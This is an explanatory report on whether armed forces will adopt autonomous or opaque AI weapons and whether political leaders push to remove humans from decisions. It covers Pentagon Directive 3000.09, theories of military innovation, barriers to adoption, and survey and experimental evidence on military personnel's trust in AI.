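# Would armed forces adopt highly autonomous or opaque AI, and do political leaders push them to remove humans from decisions?

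## What is a highly autonomous or opaque weapon, and who decides whether to use one?

Armed forces already own weapons that can select and attack a target without a person approving the shot. They also own software that recommends targets for reasons its users cannot inspect. Two predictions conflict on how far armed forces will go in adopting such systems.

One argument is that armed forces will refuse highly autonomous or opaque weapons. The lives of soldiers, sailors and pilots depend on their equipment, so on this view they will not accept a weapon they cannot understand or control, and their officers will not force it on them.

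The rival prediction is that political leaders (heads of government, ministers, their civilian appointees and legislators) will press for automation over officers' objections. On this view, military reluctance may slow adoption, but political leaders will eventually prevail because they control the money and hold the legal authority.

Testing either prediction takes some care with words, because people use "autonomous", "AI" and "adopt" for several different things.

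### Autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons

Governments have argued for more than a decade about what an autonomous weapon is. According to Outlook India's *Who Decides What Gets Hit?*, states agreed on the basic elements of a definition only in September 2026. Many debates still borrow from an older American text, Directive 3000.09, which is the US Department of Defense's policy on autonomy in weapon systems. The department (also known as the Pentagon, and called the Department of War by the Trump administration) issued the directive in 2012 and revised it in *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update within 90 days, but news coverage up to early December 2026 had reported no newer version.

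The directive's glossary defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by ...". Selecting means identifying a particular object or group for attack. A semi-autonomous weapon system engages only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected.

The distinction therefore depends on whether a person or the weapon chooses the target. The software of a semi-autonomous weapon may do nearly everything else. It may find and track possible targets, point them out to the operator, rank the ones the operator has selected, time the shot and steer the missile to its target. A "fire and forget" missile, which guides itself after launch, is semi-autonomous because a person chose its target beforehand.

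A lot then depends on how specifically the operator has to define a group. Under the directive, a particular formation of enemy tanks qualifies, but every tank of a certain model does not. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* describes a harder case, in which a brigade sends a swarm of drones against a tank formation that its reconnaissance aircraft saw 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered to find cover. If the drones then hunt for single tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation, the directive's text does not settle whether the operator or the drones selected those targets.

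Whether a weapon is autonomous does not depend on whether it uses artificial intelligence. Michael Horowitz, who in 2023 ran the Pentagon office that receives requests to approve autonomous weapons, told reporters that such weapons are "certainly not synonymous with artificial intelligence" (Breaking Defense, 2023). A weapon that follows a few fixed rules can be autonomous, while a missile with an advanced image-recognition system can be only semi-autonomous.

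Public debate mostly uses terms that don't appear in the directive. With a human *in* the loop, a system acts only after a person starts or approves the action. With a human *on* the loop, it acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With a human *out of* the loop, it acts and nobody can stop it in time. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, matches "in the loop" with semi-autonomous weapons, "on the loop" with operator-supervised weapons, and "out of the loop" with autonomous weapons.

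The directive classes an operator-supervised weapon as one kind of autonomous weapon, so a gun that picks its own targets is autonomous even if a sailor sits beside it and can switch it off. "Autonomous" therefore covers both "on the loop" and "out of the loop" weapons, and a news report that a country has fielded an autonomous weapon doesn't establish which kind it is. Outlook India notes that the loop terms are not agreed legal categories, and that how much control a person really has depends on the weapon's design, how a force deploys it, and whether there is time to intervene.

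### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

American policy does not forbid autonomous weapons, as the Congressional Research Service states explicitly, though press reports have often claimed that it does. Senior officials have not publicly confirmed whether the United States is developing any lethal ones. The directive's central rule is that both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons must be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

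Judgment here covers how, when, where and why a force uses the weapon, not just control of the trigger. A commander who studies an area, decides that an autonomous weapon suits it and sends one in has exercised judgment, even if no person sees the target before the weapon strikes. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) explicitly concludes that the rule does not mean that a human is in the loop.

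The word "appropriate" is deliberately flexible because, as a 2018 US government paper explained, no fixed level of judgment fits every weapon and every kind of fighting. *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026), published by the Lieber Institute, the law-of-war centre at the West Point military academy, notes that during a heavy attack, a defensive system that shoots down drones may need less human input when it fires than a loitering munition (a drone that circles until it finds a target) over a crowded city. At UN talks in Geneva in March 2026, more than 70 states supported a binding standard of human control. The American delegation rejected the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead.

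There is a real case for a flexible standard, since a rule strict enough for a city would leave a ship or a base defenceless against a salvo. But the directive sets no minimum level of human judgment, and the Lieber Institute's two contributors, who present the American position sympathetically, warn that without stronger safeguards the standard could be "more formal than substantive". The directive is firmer about time and area. A weapon must complete its attacks within a period and an area that match the commander's intentions, and if it cannot, it must break off or ask the operator for further input. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft that would write the human-judgment requirement into law, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*.

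### Autonomy, complexity and opacity

The claim that soldiers will refuse weapons they "cannot understand or control" conflates three properties that can occur separately. Autonomy is what a system does without human help. Complexity is how hard the system is to operate and maintain. Opacity is the degree to which users cannot tell how the system reached a given output.

Israel's Harpy drone is a fair example of autonomy with little of the other two. Since the early 1990s it has been able to find, attack and destroy radar transmitters by itself, and Just Security describes it as arguably an autonomous weapon under the Pentagon's definition. Yet its crew launch it and then leave it alone, and anyone can understand that it dived where it did because a radar was transmitting there.

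The Apache attack helicopter, as the US Army first fielded it in the 1980s, was complex but neither autonomous nor opaque. It needed two highly trained aviators and a great deal of skilled maintenance, but it did not select targets itself, and a mechanic could trace a fault to a part.

Opacity without autonomy is easiest to find in software. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) describes the face-recognition service of Clearview AI, a company that claims to have a collection of 10 billion images and has offered the service to Ukraine. A user submits a photograph and gets back possible matches. This takes little skill, and the software does nothing further by itself, but the user cannot see what in the two faces produced the match, and the system's overall reliability is unclear. The service is a decision-support system, meaning software that finds, ranks or recommends targets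 or actions and leaves the decision to a person. Such systems date from the 1970s, and the early ones used intricate decision trees, chains of rules that an expert could in principle follow from start to finish. Developers now train them on large amounts of data instead, which can make a tool opaque even though it does the same job as before.

Directive 3000.09 addresses opacity by requiring designers to use technologies and data sources that are "transparent to, auditable by, and explainable by relevant personnel". The glossary does not define "relevant personnel", so a system that only an engineer at a test range can explain might satisfy the rule. For operators, the directive separately requires controls that a trained person can readily understand, clear feedback on what the system is doing, a clear way to switch functions on and off, and training in what the system's autonomy can and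 cannot do. A crew could have all of that and still be unable to explain why the weapon chose one truck and not the one behind it. The refusal prediction is largely about whether soldiers will accept that.

The directive also excludes systems that are not weapons, such as Clearview's stand-alone software. Broader Pentagon guidance on responsible AI still applies, including a 2021 memo with six tenets, but projects do not always follow it. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes an October 2026 review by the Government Accountability Office, the audit arm of Congress, which questioned officials on 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Four said their project's requirements were not aligned with the tenets. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment. The sample is small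 and some of the projects were at an early stage, but it shows that the tenets are not always included in the requirements engineers build to.

### Funding, fielding, use and delegation

"Adopting" a weapon involves four decisions, and different people control them. The American arrangements are a convenient illustration.

Political leaders have the first say over funding. Congress votes the money and can forbid spending on a particular kind of weapon, and the defense secretary's office steers the requests. The services (army, navy, air force and so on) then do most of the buying. According to the National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*, most acquisition money and execution would apparently stay with the military departments even under Project Agincourt, the Pentagon's 2026 plan to build up a command for autonomous warfare. A service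 that dislikes a weapon can probably slow its purchase somewhat.

Fielding means making a weapon available for operational use, as opposed to tests and exercises. Under the directive, most new autonomous weapons need approval from three officials before formal development and again before fielding. Two are under secretaries, who are civilian appointees, and the third is the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's second-highest military officer. All three must approve, so the officer has a veto. But the deputy secretary of defense, another civilian, can waive the review in cases of "urgent military need", and an under secretary may request the waiver, so on paper civilians can bypass the veto. Since the defense act for fiscal year 2026, the Pentagon has had to notify Congress of any waiver. Some weapons are exempt from this review, including supervised systems that defend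 bases, ships or vehicles against incoming drones and missiles. The services write the doctrine and train and certify the operators.

Combatant commanders, the senior officers who run operations in a region, decide whether to use a weapon in combat, as do the front-line users beneath them, who can leave it unused. Pentagon leaders recognise that delivering a weapon does not ensure its use. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's September 2026 memo on counter-drone equipment sets the principle that delivering a system is a success only if operators can use it lawfully and safely, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. The two officials in charge of Project Agincourt promised in an October letter, quoted in MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare*, that new systems "will not be declared ready on paper".

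Many weapons can run in more than one mode, so someone must also decide whether to delegate the decision to fire. Political leaders and senior staffs set the upper limit, and a combatant commander may not use a weapon with more autonomy than its approval allows. Within that limit, commanders and crews can keep more of the decision for themselves. For example, the Altius drone, made by the American company Anduril, can carry out a whole mission alone, and Anduril has marketed it with an operator "on the loop". But the company's chief executive said in a 2023 interview that the operator still makes the final call once the drone has identified a possible target. Just Security concludes that the Altius, though potentially autonomous, is reportedly being used as a semi-autonomous weapon by choice.

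A weapon can be funded and fielded, and soldiers may still stop using it in combat. Suppose a legislature pays for 300 truck-mounted guns that detect small drones and shoot them down by themselves while a soldier watches. The guns pass their tests, and the army trains crews and sends the guns to bases near the front. In the second week, one gun rates a returning friendly drone as hostile and swings towards it. The crew stop the gun in time, but the screen shows only a score, and neither they nor the manufacturer's technician can work out why it was high. The sergeant switches the gun off and posts machine-gunners on the roof. Other crews hear what happened and do the same. The ministry still counts all 300 guns as adopted, although nobody at the front uses them.

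Contracts and delivery figures are therefore weak evidence of whether soldiers accept a weapon. Even heavy use doesn't tell us much about whether anyone has handed over the decision to fire, since the crews may be approving every shot.

Whether the sergeant was right depends on how often the gun errs compared with the machine-gunners. Automation bias is relying on a machine's output more than its accuracy warrants, as when a soldier approves a target because the software marked it, without checking the picture that would have shown him a bus. Algorithm aversion is rejecting a machine's output more than its accuracy warrants. The sergeant's crew would be showing it if their gun, despite its unexplained scores, made fewer mistakes than the machine-gunners. Wood and colleagues list automation bias among the common objections to decision-support systems, but counting how often soldiers accept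 or reject a machine's advice cannot establish either error unless someone also knows how often the machine was right.

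## Why might armed forces refuse systems that front-line users cannot understand?

The refusal prediction rests on an argument about front-line users, meaning the soldiers, sailors, pilots and controllers who operate a system in combat or depend on it there. It runs roughly as follows:

1. Users can die if the system fails.
2. They have little time to learn it, and the people who have learned it soon move on.
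3. Combat differs from the conditions in which engineers tested the system, so a good test record is only a partial guide.
4. Commanders answer for what the system does, which gives them reason to share their crews' caution.
5. Armed forces will therefore reject systems whose behaviour users cannot predict, or will buy them and leave them unused.

Many people state the conclusion in terms of understanding rather than prediction. These are different claims, because a soldier can predict what a device will do without understanding how it works.

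### How well the premises hold

Much of the recent evidence comes from *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026), a study for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank. Jake Steckler drew on his experience as a US Army aviation officer and on interviews with people in the Pentagon, the Ukrainian armed forces, the defence industry and universities.

Users' lives depend on some systems much more than on others. A pilot is in danger if the unmanned aircraft flying alongside makes a bad turn, whereas the pilot of a cheap attack drone is usually some distance away when it crashes. One soldier told Steckler that front-line failures of new technology did not worry his side at all: "If something goes bad, we simply stop using it." When software at a headquarters ranks targets, the people near the target bear most of the risk. So users should be most demanding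 about defensive systems and machines that fight close to them. They can be more relaxed about expendable drones, although a drone that fails to stop an assault can still get soldiers killed.

Training time varies widely. US Army operators of larger drones need at least a year of schooling before they fly real missions, while the army's new course on small drones lasts three weeks and some Marine Corps courses last two days. Soldiers in Ukraine say that the pilot of a first-person-view drone (a small drone flown through its own camera) needs about three months to become even minimally effective. Steckler gives no figures for turnover, so that half of the premise has less support. Short training can also be a reason to want autonomy, since piloting a drone that steers itself takes less skill. But learning when such a drone goes wrong may take longer than learning to steer one by hand.

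The best-supported reason is that systems can perform worse in combat than in tests. On the small computers that a drone can carry, the leading object-detection models do roughly 30 percent worse than their laboratory versions. US Marines once fooled an AI surveillance camera by hiding in cardboard boxes and pretending to be trees. The Switchblade, an American loitering munition, did badly in Ukraine because its initial tests had not prepared it for the jamming there.

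The computer scientist David Parnas saw this problem in the 1980s, when he resigned from a panel advising on the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's missile-defence project. *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (Lindsay, 2023) revisits his reasons. Fire-control software has to contain assumptions about the enemy's weapons and decoys, but the enemy can change both on the day of battle, and nobody can test the software under realistic conditions beforehand. Other military software became reliable only because programmers repaired it in the field, sometimes flying out to ships by helicopter, and a missile war lasting 30 to 90 minutes would leave no time for such repairs.

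A long war does leave time to find out what works. Ukraine has cut its approval process for unmanned systems from one or two years to as little as two weeks, and its units test them at the front. The gap is therefore widest when a war begins, and it can widen again whenever the enemy changes tactics. American forces may start with a wider gap than necessary, because in May 2025 the Pentagon ordered its testing office's staff cut by nearly 74 percent and its budget by 80 percent.

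Commanders answer for results in combat, where the law of armed conflict and local rules of engagement bind them and a bad strike may lead to an investigation. In peacetime they are often judged on other things. From 2014 the US Army paired its Apache helicopters with the Shadow, an ageing reconnaissance drone that took a long time to launch, could not fly in wind and rain that the Apache handled, and gave busy aircrews more work. Commanders could gain by praising the drone at home and then leaving it behind when they went to war. The army named Steckler's squadron its top aviation battalion in 2021, partly for its commitment to the pairing. The army kept the programme going until 2025 and was still publishing papers in praise of the idea in 2024, months after announcing that the programme would end. Meanwhile, some units deployed to fight without their Shadows, and one company commander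 explained that they had "more reliable and lethal" reconnaissance platforms available.

Soldiers do leave equipment unused, as the argument predicts, but it is less clear that opacity is the cause. The complaints about the Shadow concerned weather, launch times and workload, not unexplained decisions. A closer case is from the US Navy's fighting with the Houthi movement in Yemen in 2024, when a warship captain put off installing an AI-based software update. A defence official told Steckler that the captain was uncertain about using the AI system in combat. Steckler blames a lack of doctrine and training. But the captain might have refused any software change in the middle of a fight, and we can't tell which explanation is right from a single second-hand anecdote.

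### Theories of military change

Political scientists were arguing about why armed forces resist new methods long before AI. The classic account is Barry Posen's *The Sources of Military Doctrine* (1984), which covers France, Britain and Germany between the world wars. Posen drew on organisation theory, which holds that large organisations run on routines and try to avoid uncertainty that would upset them. Armed forces face more uncertainty than most. The Niskanen Center, an American think tank, summarises the sources of uncertainty that Posen listed in a later essay. They include politics, civilian officials who control resources and may intervene, members with differing motives, the scarcity of realistic practice, and combat itself.

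A weapon that its crew cannot predict makes all of this worse. But Posen's reasoning gives officers no grounds to prefer people to machines as such. According to lecture notes on military organisations from MIT OpenCourseWare, an organisation is also uncertain about how its own parts will work together. A machine that does the same thing every time could reduce that uncertainty, and an officer who dislikes surprises might welcome it.

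In Posen's model, as Small Wars Journal (2025) describes it, civilian policymakers make armed forces change. They lack the knowledge to write new doctrine themselves, so they rely on military "mavericks", officers who agree that the change is necessary. His theory thus partly supports both rival predictions, since officers resist change and politicians overcome that resistance with the help of a few dissenters.

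In *Winning the Next War* (1991), Stephen Rosen argued that senior officers drive military innovation, mainly through how they organise the service and whom they promote. He thought civilian leaders, scientists and industry could speed up or protect an innovation but were not the main force behind it. On his account, a new way of fighting fails if the young officers who take it up then miss promotion.

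By that standard, the US Army has made little effort. Its drone operators are enlisted soldiers who earn less than helicopter crews and still do the menial jobs that go with their rank. According to Steckler, people who went through its AI scholar programme had worse promotion outcomes than the army at large. In 2016 the general in charge of the army's aviation centre argued against buying more unmanned aircraft because "you start taking away from manned platforms". Some apparent distrust of machines may therefore come from officers protecting their branch and their careers, and changing promotion rules could reduce it. Rosen's view is also a problem for the prediction that armed forces will refuse these systems, because if senior officers can drive innovation, they can also drive automation, even over the objections of the crews below them.

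Attitudes matter much less in the adoption-capacity theory of *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), which Michael Horowitz wrote before his time at the Pentagon. The theory has two variables. One is cost, meaning whether a state can afford to buy or build the technology. The other is organisational capital, meaning whether its armed forces can make the changes in recruiting, training and operations that the technology requires.

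Autonomous drones can be cheap but still require a lot of work from the armies that use them. A Ukrainian company sells an AI guidance module for $300 per drone. But to use such drones in large numbers, an army has to keep them clear of its helicopters and artillery shells, allocate radio frequencies, store and move huge quantities of batteries, and train people to do it all. This could take years even if the army trusted the drones completely.

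Organisational capital is hard to measure, however. In an H-Diplo/ISSF exchange about how terrorist groups took up suicide bombing, critics objected that Horowitz had used a group's age as a measure of its flexibility, and argued that size was a better guide. Without an agreed measure, analysts can too easily conclude afterwards that any slow adopter lacked organisational capital.

*Prediction and Judgment* (Goldfarb and Lindsay, 2022) draws on the economics of AI to divide a decision into data, prediction, judgment and action. Prediction means filling in missing information, such as what a blurred shape in a photograph is, and machine learning makes it easier. Judgment means deciding which outcomes are worth having. A weather model can give the chance of rain, but whether to carry an umbrella depends on how much a person minds getting wet. As prediction gets easier, good data and clear judgment,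 which are both scarce in war, become more valuable.

Maven, the Pentagon's targeting software, made it faster to find targets, but someone still had to work out whether hitting them would help to win the war. An official at the US agency that analyses satellite imagery said that computer vision raised the number of targets processed from fewer than 100 a day to 1,000, and that adding Anthropic's Claude model raised it to 5,000. American forces struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days of the 2026 war with Iran, yet Steckler argues that this did not bring strategic success.

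Goldfarb and Lindsay conclude that armed forces that adopt AI will become more complex and depend more on people. This predicts that armed forces will adopt AI without replacing people, which fits neither the idea that soldiers will refuse AI nor the idea that politicians will use it to get rid of soldiers.

Lindsay then argues that data and judgment are good enough for automation only where institutions, meaning shared rules, standards and routines, keep the problem stable. The economist Erik Brynjolfsson and the computer scientist Tom Mitchell listed eight conditions that favour machine learning, and Lindsay finds that war rarely meets them. They include clear inputs and outputs, plenty of past examples, a task that does not change quickly, and no need for a detailed explanation of how the system reached its decision. Commanders often need such an explanation, because they press subordinates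 to justify their advice and because courts martial may examine a decision later. Only the condition of tolerance for error looks easier to meet in war. Lindsay therefore expects automation to do best in logistics, administration and intelligence analysis.

One of the eight conditions, that the task requires no long chains of reasoning, matters less now because AI models have become far better at such reasoning since 2023. The enemy still creates difficulties, because old training data is a poor guide to an opponent who keeps changing tactics, however capable the model is.

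### What slows AI in the US military

Steckler used autonomous drones as a case study and sorted the obstacles to military AI into eight kinds. He also considered how each obstacle would fare in a total war against an equally powerful country such as China.

| Barrier | Example | What Steckler expects in a total war |
|---|---|---|
| Technical problems | Small drones cannot carry the computers and batteries that the best models need | Money and talent help, but the hardest problems may remain |
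| Cultural inertia | Army aviators treated drones as helpers for helicopters | It persists at first, then gives way |
| Bureaucratic processes | Replicator, a 2023 plan to field thousands of autonomous systems within two years, had delivered only hundreds of drones by August 2025 | Processes speed up |
| Political obstacles | Congress repeatedly stopped the air force from retiring an old drone | These are among the first to fall |
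| Industrial challenges | The United States relies on China for batteries and rare earths | Output rises, but key parts stay scarce |
| Testing and evaluation | The navy's Fire Scout unmanned helicopter flew in 2013 but was not ready for operations until 2019 | Testing speeds up, but a minimum standard of safety remains |
| Integration | Replicator's drones came with no new doctrine for using them | It stays difficult, however urgent the need |
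| Human oversight | Pilots in Afghanistan in the late 2010s waited up to an hour for clearance to fire | Some steps speed up, but commanders keep their authority over the use of force |

Front-line users' trust matters mainly to three of the barriers to adoption: culture, testing and integration. Most of the other barriers would slow adoption even if every soldier fully trusted the drones. The US military's slow adoption of autonomous weapons is therefore weak evidence that its soldiers are refusing them.

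The categories are Steckler's own judgment, and he does not estimate how much delay each barrier causes. His expectations about a total war rest largely on analogies with Ukraine and the Second World War. Senior leaders in Ukraine were initially skeptical of first-person-view drones, which seemed low-tech, but demand from the front overrode their resistance. This is almost the reverse of the predicted refusal, although human pilots fly those drones, so the case provides little evidence about opaque ones.

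Steckler also expects that even in a total war no commander will field equipment that puts his own forces at unacceptable risk. He thinks the military would more likely buy simple systems in bulk than wait for advanced autonomous ones. His own historical examples give some reason to doubt that commanders are so careful, and suggest that forces accept more risk when they badly need a weapon. The US military rushed the M-16 rifle to Vietnam, where it was prone to fail when marines used it. In the Second World War it put the B-29 bomber into production before testing was complete, and lost more of the aircraft to engine problems than to enemy fire.

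### Opacity or unpredictability?

Soldiers already trust their lives to devices whose workings few of them could explain, such as satellite-navigation receivers and night-vision goggles. They know what each device does and roughly when it fails. Armies accept most of their electronics on this basis, so they do not refuse a system merely because its users cannot explain how it works.

AI can also make a complicated system easier to use. Steckler cites a March 2025 report by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, which found that AI-assisted navigation raised the share of drones reaching their targets from roughly 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent. The strikes were still imprecise, but pilots who keep losing their drones' signal to jamming can want that improvement without understanding neural networks.

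In *Explainable AI in the military domain* (2024), Nathan Wood, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, argues that the people who deploy a system need to be able to predict its behaviour, and that they can do so without a full explanation of it. The users of a simple radar-seeking missile, for example, only have to know when it will work properly.

Wood thinks explanations of opaque systems help the engineers who design and repair them far more than the soldiers who use them. If a weapon operates with no human in or on the loop, nobody can read an explanation before it fires, and even when someone is watching, the explanation may mislead them. He describes an image-recognition system that produced heat maps of the points it had relied on. The map supporting "Siberian husky" looked almost the same as the map supporting "transverse flute", so a user who checked it would have learned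 very little. A fuller explanation might be more accurate, but a soldier under fire has no time to study it. He also worries that commanders will treat explainability as a formality and give the system to people who barely know it.

His alternative model is the combat dog. Nobody can inspect a dog's reasons, but a handler who has trained with it for a long time knows when it will obey and when it is likely to misbehave. An animal psychologist may know more about dogs in general and still be worse at predicting this one. For a drone to be predictable, the user needs to know how it will respond if it meets a particular obstacle, but doesn't need to know every action in advance. Nobody could know every movement a drone or a soldier will make in an unmapped tunnel, because nobody knows what is down there.

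This is persuasive about what a user needs at the moment of firing, but explanations have other uses. Lindsay's point about commanders and courts martial still applies, since an officer who has to justify a strike afterwards needs to say more than that the machine was usually reliable. The Pentagon and the International Committee of the Red Cross both treat explainability as relevant to responsible use. But an investigator might accept an engineer's explanation, which fits the looser reading of Directive 3000.09's rule that "relevant personnel" must be able to explain the technology.

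A more practical weakness of the dog comparison is that familiarity takes time. A dog can stay with one handler, but a drone's operator may have joined the unit last month after a three-week course. A software update can also change a system overnight, and the crew's experience with the old version may then mislead them. Thousands of copies can also share one fault, which an enemy will look for. Wood assumes that developers act in good faith and test their systems extensively, and that the systems do not go on learning once deployed. Under those assumptions, a well-trained, stable crew could reasonably rely on an opaque weapon, but a newly formed crew with a newly updated weapon could not.

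Soldiers and officers complain mostly about performance. The company commander wanted more reliable reconnaissance, and Ukraine's commander-in-chief, Oleksandr Syrskyi, warned in August 2025 that AI "can make mistakes". Such remarks fit an objection to unpredictability better than one to opacity. But they are only anecdotes, and the two problems often occur together, because a crew that cannot see how a system works can judge it only by its record. A proper test would have crews choose between an opaque system with a long, steady record and an explainable one that fails erratically. Surveys and experiments with military personnel come closer to that test than interviews do.

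If the real objection to opaque systems is that they are unpredictable, refusal should be most common when a system is new and the war has just begun. It should become less common as crews learn what the system does, unless updates or enemy tactics keep making their experience outdated. This pattern is more plausible than a general refusal of opaque weapons.

Developers of advanced AI have not solved unpredictability either. The leading AI companies know far more about their models than a front-line user would, yet Steckler notes that they have voiced concern about relying on large language models for high-stakes decisions, because the models still make things up. AI agents, which carry out tasks by themselves, are a technical advance, but he finds they are not yet consistently accurate.

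## Do officers and soldiers trust AI when they are asked or tested?

Since 2019, researchers have surveyed or tested a few thousand military personnel on AI and autonomous weapons. No study has directly tested whether opacity or unpredictability bothers them more. But some experiments come fairly close, and they measure what people do with a machine's advice as well as what they think of it.

### The West Point experiment

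In May 2025, 236 cadets at West Point took part in an experiment on how people use advice from AI. *What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared them with 702 members of the public in nine countries, who were all aged 25 or under and had some university education.

Each participant looked at pictures of aircraft and decided whether each one belonged to their own country or to an enemy. The taper of the wings, the shape of the wing tips and the shape of the tail showed which side an aircraft was on. Participants did five practice rounds with feedback, then ten harder rounds with a limit of 10 or 7 seconds and part of the aircraft hidden. In most rounds, after answering, they saw a message with an adviser's verdict and could keep or change their answer. The message described the adviser as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and as either extensively tested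 for these conditions or still in testing. The researchers decided at random whether the advice was right.

Suppose a cadet correctly marks an aircraft as friendly, the AI labels it an enemy, and the cadet switches to "enemy". The researchers count that as automation bias. They sorted the rounds with AI advice like this:

| | AI advice was right | AI advice was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Participant changed the answer to match | Correct use | Automation bias |
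| Participant did not change the answer | Algorithm aversion | Correct rejection |

Kahn and colleagues used only the five easier rounds, in which participants could check the advice by looking carefully at the picture. Cadets showed automation bias, giving up a right answer because the AI contradicted it, in 3.9 percent of these rounds, and the public did in 9.0 percent. These percentages understate the problem because they include rounds in which the AI was right and nobody could have made the error. For rounds with wrong advice, after adjusting for age, sex, practice scores and participants' knowledge of and trust in AI, the researchers estimate 8.3 percent for cadets (95 percent confidence interval 4.4 to 12.1) and 18.2 percent for the public (15.0 to 21.3). The intervals do not overlap, and the estimated rate for cadets is less than half that for the public.

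The evidence for algorithm aversion is much weaker than it looks. Kahn and colleagues report aversion rates of 44.4 percent for cadets and 45.1 percent for the public, and conclude that both groups were far more likely to reject right advice than to follow wrong advice. But they seem to have counted everyone who kept their answer when the AI was right, including people whose answer the AI had just confirmed. The AI's advice should have been right in about 258 of the cadets' 516 easier rounds with AI advice, and the researchers coded 229 as aversion. Since cadets got 77 percent of the practice rounds right, they had probably agreed with the AI from the start in most of those 229. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot separate distrust of the system from confidence in one's first answer.

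Cadets responded more to the adviser's testing record than to whether it was a machine. They changed 8.5 percent of their answers when the adviser had been extensively tested and 4.6 percent when it had not, but the rates for AI and human advisers were almost the same (6.5 and 6.1 percent). The paper's summary table gives a higher overall rate of switching, 14 percent, so the differences between these rates are more reliable than the rates themselves. The cadets distinguished between tested and untested systems even though nobody explained to them how the AI had reached its answers, which fits the idea that soldiers mainly want to know how reliable a system is.

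The reason the cadets did better than the public is less clear. Kahn and colleagues think West Point's training probably helped, though they say they cannot prove it. Cadets knew more about AI, but knowledge of AI did not predict who made the error once the analysis controlled for group. The public took the test in 2022, when far fewer people had used a chatbot. They also got only 52 percent of the practice rounds right, barely better than guessing, and someone who is guessing has good reason to take advice. The adjustment for practice scores should reduce that problem, but five rounds are a crude measure of skill.

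The public sample came from a larger experiment that gave the same task to 9,000 adults in the United States, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden, Britain, and the cities of China and Russia. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn described it in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), which a journal published in 2024. People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those who knew a little were the most prone to automation bias, and the effect levelled off among those who knew the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overrate their knowledge.

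If the same curve holds for soldiers, a short course on an AI system could turn a wary recruit into an overconfident one. This is a concern because some drone courses last only days or weeks. But the curve is uncertain for experts because the sample contained few of them. Only 25 of the 9,000 people answered both of the survey's AI quiz questions correctly, compared with 33 of the 236 cadets.

### Approving strikes

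In *Black Box Warfare* (2026), Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross tested something closer to a real targeting decision than identifying aircraft in pictures, where mistakes have no consequences. According to the abstract, which Schneier (2026) reposted in *AI for Military Support*, they built a replica of an AI decision-support system that a military had used for targeting and ran two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel.

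*The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) describes a study by three researchers in which participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from software. The gap was widest when the strike would cause a lot of collateral damage, and it disappeared when participants got more detailed information. The researchers found no automation bias, although Shereshevsky warns that this is a single study with clear limitations.

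This experiment is probably the best support for the view that users resist opaque systems. Participants trusted a bare recommendation less when it came from a machine, and the difference disappeared when they had more information. But the extra information may have helped them judge the target rather than understand the software. The experiment also doesn't show whether their caution was a mistake, which depends on how accurate the software was compared with the officers.

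The Israeli participants treated AI and human sources differently, while the West Point cadets did not. A difference in stakes may explain this, since earlier research on algorithm aversion found that people become more cautious about algorithms as decisions become more serious. But the two tasks differed in so many other ways that this is only a guess.

### Which systems senior officers say they would trust

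In October 2023, Paul Lushenko, who teaches at the US Army War College, surveyed student officers at the Army and Naval War Colleges and received nearly 100 usable responses (Lushenko 2024, *Trust but verify*). The US military draws its generals and admirals from these students.

Each officer read nine short scenarios about a large war in which the US Army uses a new AI technology against an equally powerful enemy. The scenarios varied nine features at random, including the technology's purpose, its precision, how much it did by itself and how many civilians died. Because the features varied independently, Lushenko could estimate how much each one mattered. Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, converted the officers' ratings to a scale from 0 (strong distrust) to 1 (strong trust):

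| Feature of the scenario | Average trust |
|---|---|
| Highest number of civilian deaths | 0.47 |
| Fully autonomous | 0.59 |
| Lowest precision | 0.59 |
| International regulation | 0.67 |
| Control shared between person and machine | 0.68 |
| Used to collect intelligence | 0.68 |
| Highest precision | 0.70 |

Lushenko stresses that officers are skeptical of AI and that trust is "not a foregone conclusion", but his results also support a more positive reading. Of these averages, only the one for the highest number of civilian deaths falls below the midpoint of the scale, so even fully autonomous systems got more trust than distrust. However, the average for fully autonomous systems covers harmless uses as well as lethal ones, and trust dropped by a further 0.12 when such a system carried out strikes. One officer wanted precision above 95 percent for "strike systems without a human to hold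 accountable".

Whether China or Russia had adopted the technology made no clear difference to the officers' trust in it, though politicians and generals often argue that America must automate because its rivals will.

The main weakness is the small sample, which Lushenko says does not represent the US military or even the two services. Some random combinations were also strange, such as a communications relay that kills civilians. He presents the results as evidence about strategic decisions, but the scenario described an army using a technology in a war, so it is hard to know which kind of decision the officers had in mind.

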